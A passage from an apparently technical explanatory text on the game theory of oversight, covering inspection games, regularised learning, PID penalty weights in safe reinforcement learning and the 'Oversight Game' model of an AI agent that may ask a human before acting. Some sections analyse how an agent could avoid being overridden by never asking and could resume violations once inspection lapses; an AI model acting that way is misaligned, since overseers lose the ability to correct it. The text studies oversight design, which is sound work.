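| 0 | 0.227 | −1.10 | 42 |
| 0.1 | 0.216 | −1.06 | 23 |
| 0.25 | 0.200 | −1.00 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.173 | −0.90 | 8 |
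| 1 | 0.120 | −0.70 | 5 |

A baseline below 0.25 raises violations. The pull then lowers inspections, and violations rise until the gain from inspecting is large enough to bring inspections back up. An office that damps its swings by returning to a low "normal" level of inspection therefore gets a steadier but higher violation rate. In this game, a high baseline is better in both respects as long as violations do enough harm. If h were 0, the overseer would lose 0.03 a round with a baseline of 0.5 and gain 0.03 with a baseline of 0.

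The damping and the shift both grow in proportion to the strength of the pull. With a baseline of 0.5 and a strength of 0.75, the resting violation rate reaches zero. The pull is then strong enough to hold inspections at the break-even rate by itself, however unprofitable they are, and the overseer has in effect become the leader described in the seventh section.

Suppose the agent has the pull instead, and its violation rate drifts towards 0.5 with a strength of 0.1 because it sometimes acts at random. The cycle still dies out, but the violation rate now settles at exactly 0.20 and the inspection rate rises to 0.30. An overseer that faces erratic agents may therefore not need to do anything to damp the cycle, but it will inspect more often.

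### Regularisation and the shifted resting point

The pull is an example of *regularisation*, which adds a term to a problem to make its solutions better behaved. The learners in the fourth section also used a regulariser, but Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that they cycle anyway. Their regulariser smooths the choice a player makes from its running total of payoffs without making the total fade, whereas adding the term to the payoffs does make it fade.

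Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, study the second kind. Each player has a reference policy and pays a charge for departing from it. The charge for an action is η times the logarithm of its current probability divided by its reference probability. For an agent in the running game with even odds as its reference, the log-odds X of violating then follow

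X′ = 1 − 4y − ηX

This is ordinary replicator dynamics except for the last term, which makes the agent gradually forget old payoffs. Such forgetting was mentioned in the fourth section as one way to end a cycle.

Perolat and colleagues prove that this makes play converge instead of recurring in zero-sum games and a wider class called monotone games. A standard measure of the distance to the resting point shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ηt), so with η = 0.1 it halves at least every seven time units. But the resting point is an equilibrium of the altered game. In the running example, if both sides use even odds as their reference and η = 0.1, the rates settle at x = 0.18 and y = 0.29, both different from their equilibrium values in the original game.

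Stronger regularisation therefore speeds up settling but causes a larger shift. In experiments with Leduc poker, a small card game, Perolat and colleagues got their best result by gradually reducing the regularisation strength η from 1 to 0.05, and they report that learning could diverge when η was lower.

They also show how to remove the shift. Once play has settled, the players take the policies they have reached as their new references and start again. If all the equilibria of the original game are interior, the successive resting points converge to one of them. In the running game, an overseer with a one-sided pull needs to do this only once. It first settles at an inspection rate of 0.25, and with that rate as its new reference, the violation rate returns to 0.20. But an overseer that wants fewer violations has no reason to remove the shift, which is a drawback only for someone trying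 to find the original equilibrium.

Abe and colleagues explain why regularising just one side changes only the other side's rate. They study zero-sum games in which one player's payoff includes a penalty equal to half the regularisation strength times the sum of its squared probabilities. If the strength is small enough, the regularised player's resting strategy is exactly an equilibrium strategy of the original game, but the opponent's may not be. The opponent can exploit any departure from equilibrium by the regularised player, lowering that player's payoff by an amount at least proportional to the distance. When regularisation is weak, departing doesn't reduce the penalty enough to make up for this loss.

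In one of their examples, a version of rock–paper–scissors with unequal payoffs, a strength of 1.5 on one side led that player to its exact equilibrium strategy. With the same strength on both sides, play settled far from the equilibrium, and with none it cycled. They prove that the distance shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, though the safe range of strengths can be extremely narrow. Finding equilibrium strategies for both players requires running the method twice, once for each player, but an overseer that only wants a steady inspection rate can stop after the first run.

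### The penalty weight in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Developers often also want it to stay within a safety limit, such as an average of 25 collisions per episode. They usually count the unsafe events as a *cost*, multiply it by a *penalty weight* λ, and subtract the result from the reward. The weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, but never drops below zero.

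The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight as a learned penalty for violations. It works as a small automatic overseer that detects every violation and adjusts how severely it penalises them. Severity matters here, unlike in the inspection game, because there are no inspection costs that could lead to fewer inspections.

To see why the weight overshoots, suppose the limit is 25 and the agent's cost would be 45 without a penalty. Each round, the cost moves halfway towards 45 − 10λ, where λ is the weight, and then λ rises by a tenth of the cost's excess over 25. The right weight is 2, which holds the cost at 25.

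| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, ordinary weight | 45 | 35 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Ordinary weight | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Cost, with proportional term | 45 | 30 | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.0 |
| Weight with proportional term | 3 | 2.75 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The ordinary weight reaches the right level in the first round, but the cost is still 45, so the weight keeps rising. By the time the cost has fallen to the limit, the weight is 3, and the agent becomes more cautious than necessary. The weight then falls too far, and the cost goes slightly over the limit in round 8. These swings die out because the agent's cost has a natural level to return to for each weight, whereas the inspection game has no such level.

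Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in engineering. An ordinary penalty weight is an *integral* controller, meaning that it adds up past errors. They observed the weight trailing the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as inspections trail violations in the fourth section. Their remedy was a *PID* controller, which combines three terms:

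- The integral term is the ordinary weight, which keeps changing until the cost meets the limit.
- The *proportional* term depends on how far the cost is above or below the limit now, so it starts to fall as soon as the cost does.
- The *derivative* term responds to how fast the cost is rising, so it can raise the weight before the cost reaches the limit. It ignores falls in cost.

The last two rows of the table add a proportional term of 0.05 times the current excess. With this term, the cost falls only 2.2 below the limit instead of 5. The term works the same way as having the overseer respond to the trend in violations, because it changes whenever the excess changes. It is zero when the cost equals the limit, so it doesn't shift the resting point as a pull does.

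Stooke and colleagues tested PID control in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots try to reach goals without touching hazards. With the ordinary weight, safety violations oscillated or overshot the limit in most of the environments. The proportional term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of settings. Making the ordinary weight adjust very quickly also stopped the oscillation, but the weight then jumped between extremes and the robots earned lower rewards. The derivative term eliminated the remaining overshoot in the task they used to illustrate it. The results with PID control were the best on the benchmark in 2020.

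Later results for PID are more mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary weights, even after considerable tuning. In one driving task, PID had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64). *LOCU* (2026) found that PID weights tracked several safety limits at once steadily only in a narrow range of settings. PID may therefore be a poor default, even if it works well when tuned for a single limit.

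### Newer controllers and a changing environment

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that is meant to separate lasting changes in cost from passing noise. It keeps a running estimate of the combined effect of everything other than the weight that raises or lowers the cost, and adjusts the weight to cancel that effect. It also starts the limit at the agent's current cost and tightens it smoothly to the intended level. In the example above, the limit would start at 45, so the weight would not build up during the first rounds.

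Zhang and colleagues report up to 74 per cent fewer violations and a 67 per cent reduction in average cost in their own tests. PID is a special case of their rule, so the advantage must come from better settings or from the smoothly tightening limit. To use their formula for a safe minimum setting, a developer would have to estimate how strongly and how quickly outside influences can change the cost. A gradual limit also permits violations early in training, so it suits a simulated robot better than a real one.

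Most proofs that penalty weights work assume the weight learns much more slowly than the agent. But according to *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026), the default settings of three widely used software packages give the weight a step size more than 100 times the agent's. Developers have a reason for this, since a weight that learns slowly would leave a limit broken for a long time.

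Baelde analyses environments that vary regularly, such as online advertising, where a program must spend a set budget each day and the same bid buys more views in the evening than at night. The weight responds to the money actually spent, but the agent learns from its own estimate of how its bids affect spending, and that estimate lags behind the real market. If this mismatch varies about twice as fast as the agent and the weight naturally oscillate, it can amplify the oscillation.

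Baelde proves that, in a simplified linear model, the amplification occurs only when the mismatch is large enough. The largest mismatch that avoids it is inversely proportional to the square root of the ratio of the weight's step size to the agent's, so at a ratio of 100 it is a tenth of what it is at a ratio of 1. If the agent and the weight use the same cost estimate, the amplification disappears at any ratio, but an error in the shared estimate becomes a permanent error in how strictly the limit applies.

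In Baelde's test with a learning agent and a large mismatch, 29 of 50 runs with an ordinary weight locked into an oscillation, compared with 2 of 50 with PID. But PID recovered little of the lost reward, while a shared cost estimate halved the loss. This is one preprint with one main experiment, but it suggests that an oscillation may come from two parts of an organisation working with different figures, and that damping would not correct that difference.

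### Limits on what damping can achieve

The overseer's pull would damp the oscillation and preserve the original equilibrium if its baseline were exactly g/p = 0.25, but the overseer must know the agent's gain and penalty to calculate that baseline. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that this difficulty is general. No learning rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game if it is *uncoupled*, meaning that each player's adjustment may depend on its own payoffs and on current play, but not on the other players' payoffs.

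Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove (2023) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* that for some games, even when the payoffs are known, no rule that changes play continuously reaches the equilibria from every starting point. Both theorems rule out a universal method, but they don't prevent a rule from working in a particular class of games, such as zero-sum games. An overseer also rarely needs the exact equilibrium. A violation rate that stays at 0.173 is better for the overseer than one that averages 0.20, whether or not that rate is an equilibrium of the original game.

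Noise is a more practical obstacle. At the equilibrium of the running game, an inspection is worth 0 to the overseer on average, but any single one yields either 4 or −1. Abe and colleagues note that optimistic methods can fail to settle when players have to estimate payoffs from noisy samples.

The problem with u and v shows why. Suppose each player's estimate has an independent random error of typical size s. With a step of η, the errors add 2η²s² to the average squared distance from the equilibrium in each round, while an extragradient update removes a fraction of about η² of that squared distance. The two effects balance at a distance of about 1.4s, whatever the step size, because smaller steps reduce the effect of the noise and the damping by the same factor.

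A fixed pull doesn't have this weakness, because it removes a fraction proportional to η instead of η². With a one-sided pull of 0.1, the remaining distance is about 0.47s at a step of 0.01 and 0.14s at a step of 0.001. But the smaller step takes about 14,000 rounds to halve a swing, instead of 1,500. An overseer that sees only a few outcomes per quarter could not wait that long.

Delay also counteracts damping. With a pull of 0.1 and a baseline of 0.5, the resting point becomes unstable again if the overseer's evidence is more than 0.31 time units old. If the overseer waits 66 rounds before using its observations, perhaps to protect itself from a patient agent, it must learn so slowly that one time unit lasts more than 200 rounds to keep the resting point stable.

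Finally, the game may change while the overseer keeps its old policy. Suppose the baseline is 0.25 and the agent's gain from a violation doubles from 1 to 2. The break-even inspection rate rises to 0.5, but the pull still draws inspections towards 0.25. With a strength of 0.1, violations settle at 22 per cent instead of 20. With a strength of 1.5, which would suppress swings very quickly in the original game, they settle at 50 per cent, and at a strength of 4 or more every agent violates. With a baseline of 0.5, violations would have settled at 20 per cent at any of these strengths.

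## When agent and overseer want partly the same thing

Damping shrinks the swings, but the agent still gains from what the overseer wants to prevent. If their interests partly coincide, an agent and overseer that are both ordinary learners may settle without damping.

The clearest case is a *potential game*, in which a function φ assigns a number to every combination of the players' choices. When one player changes its choice and the others keep theirs, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as φ does. So if players improve their own payoffs one at a time, every change raises φ. In a game with finitely many combinations, φ can't rise forever, so the changes stop at a combination where no player gains by switching alone. The players don't need to know φ or each other's payoffs.

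The running game is not a potential game. As the first section showed, one side always gains by switching, and four such switches lead back to the start. The gains add up to 4 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 9, so φ would have to end up 9 higher than it began.

### Separating common interest from conflict

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, proved that every finite game is the sum of three parts, in exactly one way. The *nonstrategic* part consists of payoffs that depend only on what the other players do, which made no difference to the learners in the fourth section. The *potential* part is a potential game and represents the players' common interest. The *harmonic* part represents conflict, with gains that lead round in a circle. Matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors have no potential part at all. (The split in the sixth section was different, because it compared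 the strength of successive versions of a player.)

With two choices per side, the harmonic part is the average gain around the circle, here 9/4 = 2.25, and the potential part is the remainder.

| Change | Gain | Harmonic part | Potential part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer starts inspecting a violator | 4 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Agent stops violating under inspection | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Overseer stops inspecting a compliant agent | 1 | 2.25 | −1.25 |
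| Agent starts violating unseen | 1 | 2.25 | −1.25 |

If both learners responded only to the potential part, the agent would settle on complying and the overseer on always inspecting, where φ is highest. In general, the harmonic part is (p + r)/4, so heavier penalties and larger rewards for catches both increase it.

Suppose the agent gives weight w to the overseer's payoff and 1 − w to its own, so that changing w adjusts the conflict between them. Each violation harms the overseer by h = 5, as in the seventh section. An unseen violation is then worth (1 − w) × 1 − w × 5 = 1 − 6w to the agent, and the harmonic part shrinks to 2.25 × (1 − w).

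| Weight w on the overseer's payoff | Value of an unseen violation | Harmonic part | Average violation rate | Average inspection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.25 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.03 | 20% | 13% |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 1.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 1.13 | 0 | 0 |

A little concern for the overseer doesn't reduce the agent's violations on average. At a weight of 0.1, the violation and inspection rates still cycle under replicator dynamics, and only the average inspection rate falls, as it does with a heavier penalty. But once the weight exceeds 1/6, the agent no longer gains from an unseen violation, and both rates fall to zero. At that point the harmonic part of the game is still five-sixths of its original size, so the two sides can settle while much of the conflict remains.

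*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) uses the decomposition to score games from 0 for pure conflict to 1 for a potential game. The score is the size of the potential part divided by the combined size of the potential and harmonic parts. In randomly generated games, a no-regret algorithm rarely settled when the score was below 0.4 and mostly did when it was above 0.6. The running game scores 0.37, and increasing the agent's weight to 1/6 raises the score to 0.45.

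The score is only a rough guide, because it depends on the units of each player's payoffs. Multiplying the overseer's payoffs by ten raises the running game's score to 0.54, but the game still cycles. It matters more whether the game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises. When Bichler and colleagues mixed the potential and harmonic parts of several auctions and contests in different proportions, their algorithm began to settle at the proportions where such an equilibrium appeared.

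### An agent that can ask

An overseer that designs the agent's rewards can build a shared interest into them. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) does this for an AI agent whose original training stays fixed. At each step the agent proposes an action, and an added layer chooses either to *play*, which carries out the proposal, or to *ask*. At the same time, a human chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*. If the agent asks and the human oversees, she can replace the action or shut the agent down. In every other case the proposal goes ahead. The model is meant for cases where people rely on an agent too much or can't keep up with it, not for an agent that tries to evade control.

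Because a choice now affects later situations, Overman and Bayati apply the potential condition to whole policies. When only one side changes its policy, its expected total discounted reward must change by the same amount as a shared function Φ. Each side's expected total is then Φ plus a term that depends only on the other side's policy.

They also make an *ask-burden* assumption, which they explain as the idea that deferring burdens the agent. Formally, however, the assumption is that the human's remainder does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. This rules out a human who gains something outside the common function from being asked, such as learning her job from the questions.

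Their first theorem is that, under these two conditions, an agent that does at least as well by playing instead of asking in some situation can't make the human worse off by switching. This follows because the agent's remainder doesn't change when the agent changes its policy, so Φ can't have fallen. The human's total changes by the change in Φ plus the change in her remainder, and neither is negative.

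The proof is short because the assumptions contain most of the conclusion. If both sides receive the same reward, the theorem shows only that what helps one helps the other. Overman and Bayati also give a version with different rewards, in which the human can intervene only by shutting the agent down. But in that version they assume that the human values the proposed action and its consequences at least as much as the agent does, which excludes an agent that gains from harming her.

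Their second theorem uses a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and a small penalty each time the agent asks or the overseer chooses to oversee. Some pairs of policies never lead to an unsafe action, and the shared reward of such a pair is minus the total of its small penalties. If a pair has the lowest expected total among these safe pairs, neither side can lower it by changing only its own policy, unless it gives up safety. The theorem shows that such a pair exists if any safe pair does, but not that learners will find it.

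A large enough penalty can replace the requirement that policies be perfectly safe, but only if every unsafe pair of policies leads to a violation with probability at least some fixed η > 0. The penalty must then exceed the combined cost of one ask and one act of oversight, divided by (1 − γ)η, where γ is the discount factor. If the agent may randomise freely, it can skip asking as rarely as it likes, so no such η exists and the required penalty has no upper limit.

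### Lava and smart locks

Overman and Bayati first tested the idea in a simulated 10-by-12 grid. They trained an agent to reach a goal along fast corridors, then put lava in three places on its route. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so her corrections were random moves that avoided lava. The agent and the human shared a reward, which fell by 50 when the agent entered lava and by 0.1 each time the agent asked or the human chose to oversee. Each learned separately from this reward.

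The violation rate fell from about 15 per cent to zero within the first 2,500 of 5,000 training rounds. Asking and overseeing both fell from about 50 per cent of steps to 28.2 per cent. In another version, asking carried a penalty only for the agent (0.05), and overseeing carried one only for the human (0.5). The agent settled into asking at about 40 per cent of steps and the human into overseeing at about 32 per cent, but violations still fell to zero.

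Overman and Bayati's main experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates tools such as email or a smart lock. For example, a user hosting a party asks the assistant to let in everyone invited by email, but doesn't say when their access should end. They used a language model to turn each scenario into a series of safe and risky steps. They then trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the "human", on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. The table gives averages over ten runs.

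| | Agent asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps, start of training | about 85% | about 85% |
| Risky steps, after training | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps, start of training | 40–50% | 40–50% |
| Safe steps, after training | 3.9% | 2.7% |

Overman and Bayati report no violation rate for this experiment, but if the two models' lapses are independent, these figures imply that the share of risky steps without a check fell from about 28 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The models also learned to stop checking harmless steps, which accounts for much of the improvement in reward.

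This is good evidence that two language models can learn to coordinate when they receive the same reward. It is much weaker evidence about whether a real person would want what the reward describes, or would keep overseeing as reliably as a model trained to do so. In these scenarios, asking is also always safe when the "human" oversees, so the "human" can't approve a harmful action by mistake.

### Settling in the wrong place

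Even with identical rewards, learning can settle on a poor arrangement. In the smart-lock scenario, the agent has to decide which guests to admit. Without a check, there is an 80 per cent chance of a mistake that costs 40, so the expected loss is 32. Asking and overseeing cost 3 each. Leaving aside the rewards for finishing the task, both sides receive:

| | Human oversees | Human trusts |
|---|---|---|
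| Agent asks | −6 | −35 |
| Agent plays | −35 | −32 |

The best outcome is for the agent to ask and the human to oversee. But if the agent always plays and the human always trusts, neither gains by changing alone, because asking a human who doesn't look loses 3, as does overseeing an agent that doesn't ask. The learners increase the common function, but they may stop at a local maximum below the best outcome.

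Which peak the agent and the human reach depends on where they start. Asking is worthwhile for the agent only if the human oversees more than 3/32, or 9.4 per cent, of the time, and overseeing is worthwhile for the human only if the agent asks more often than that. The language models started at about 85 per cent, well above this limit. In the lava experiment, the limit was roughly 0.2 per cent and both sides started near 50 per cent. Neither experiment therefore tested the more worrying case of a human who has become used to trusting a reliable agent. Under the 9.4 per cent limit, if she oversaw 5 per cent of risky steps, the agent would learn to stop asking, and she would then have no reason to oversee.

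A potential game doesn't require the players to prefer the same outcomes. Bichler and colleagues give the prisoner's dilemma a perfect score of 1, and their algorithm settles on both players defecting in that game.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Private information can lead to the same trap, as Tong shows with an example from a warehouse. A robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket is failing, but the human operator can't see this. She knows only that such proposals are hazardous 30 per cent of the time. On her scale, a hazardous grab is worth −840 on average and a safe one +430. Her expected value is therefore

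0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49

so she lets the grab go ahead. She would intervene only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 430/(430 + 840), or 34 per cent. The robot knows that the grab is hazardous, but asking costs 100 and she would trust it anyway. It doesn't ask, and the shelf probably collapses.

The robot and the operator both want to avoid the accident, and the robot has the information needed to prevent it, but they haven't agreed on what its question means. If the operator knew that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, a question would raise her estimate of the chance of a hazard from 30 to 100 per cent, and she would stop the grab. The robot isn't sure that she minds toppled stacks, but asking would be worthwhile if the chance that she does were above 100/840, or about 12 per cent. Tong sets this chance at 50 per cent, which makes the agreement worth 0.30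 × (0.50 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal on average.

If the same situation repeats and the operator keeps judging by her current estimate, she can learn from the results. In the example, one hazardous grab is enough to make her intervene the next time. Nine times in ten, the grab topples the stack or drops the item, which never happens with a sound bracket. Otherwise she sees a normal pick with some later instability, which is twice as likely with a bad bracket as with a sound one. Even this raises her estimate of the chance that the bracket is bad from 30 to 46 per cent, above the 34 per cent at which she intervenes.

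Subtler hazards take longer to detect. Suppose she starts with an estimate of 1 per cent, and a visible problem occurs in 20 per cent of hazardous grabs and 5 per cent of safe ones. If she still intervenes when her estimate exceeds 34 per cent, Tong's formula gives an average wait of between 28 and 38 hazardous grabs. This passive learning also requires the hazard to persist. If each shelf has its own bracket, she learns less about the next shelf from accidents at this one.

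The robot can speed this up by asking whenever it finds a hazard, even though the operator will trust it at first. In Tong's repeated version, the two choose at the same time, so the first ask comes too late to stop that round's grab. But the operator learns from the ask that a hazard exists, and she oversees from the next round on. With a discount factor of 0.9, asking at every hazard does better than never asking if the chance that she minds is above 13 per cent.

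Tong doesn't compare signalling with passive learning. In the warehouse example, signalling is slightly worse, because the first accident happens either way and asking early adds a penalty of 100. With the subtler hazard, signalling would prevent dozens of dangerous grabs. To prevent the first accident, the agent and overseer must agree beforehand on what an ask means.

The agent also has to ask rarely enough for its questions to be informative. In the smart-lock experiment, the trained agent was about 25 times as likely to ask at a risky step as at a safe one, so a question was strong evidence of risk. In one of the ten runs, the agent asked at 19 per cent of safe steps, and the ratio was only about 5.

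### How much conflict the guarantees can bear

In both models, the human can't override an agent that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati chose this to isolate the agent's own reasons for deferring. If the agent in the running game could avoid being overridden by not asking, it would play every time. It would gain 1 from each violation and never face the penalty of 4, however often the human chose to oversee. An agent whose interests might differ from the human's therefore needs an overseer that can inspect without being asked.

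Overman and Bayati extend their first theorem to small differences between the two sides' interests. Suppose each side's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step. If the agent benefits from playing instead of asking, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ). In the lava experiment with separate costs, κ was 0.5 and γ was 0.99, so the bound is 200, the same loss as entering the lava four times. This bound is too weak to explain why the agents avoided the lava completely.

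Another version assumes that the two sides' totals never differ by more than δ. If the agent gains more than 2δ by playing, the overseer must gain too. In one round of the running game with h = 5, an unseen violation gives the agent 1 and the overseer −5, so δ is 6. The guarantee would apply only to gains above 12, but the agent never gains more than 4 from any change.

These limits are pessimistic because they allow for the worst way interests could differ. The agent with an adjustable weight stopped violating once it gave the overseer's payoff a weight above g/(g + h), or 1/6. Such an agent complies even when nobody inspects, so it would also be safe if the human couldn't override it. The required weight falls as the harm from a violation rises. With h = 99, a weight just above 1 per cent would be enough.

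Tong's robot can also have some private interest and still have a reason to ask. Suppose it shares the operator's payoff but also receives a bonus for each grab it completes. If there is a 50% chance that the operator minds an accident, asking about a hazard under the agreed rule is worth 0.5 × (840 − bonus) − 100 to the robot, so it still asks as long as the bonus is below 640.

But this kind of compliance can end suddenly. An agent with a weight of 0.2 complies when a violation gains it 1. If the gain doubles to 2, the weight it needs to comply rises to 2/7, or about 0.29, and the agent starts violating again. The overseer won't notice because it has already stopped inspecting.
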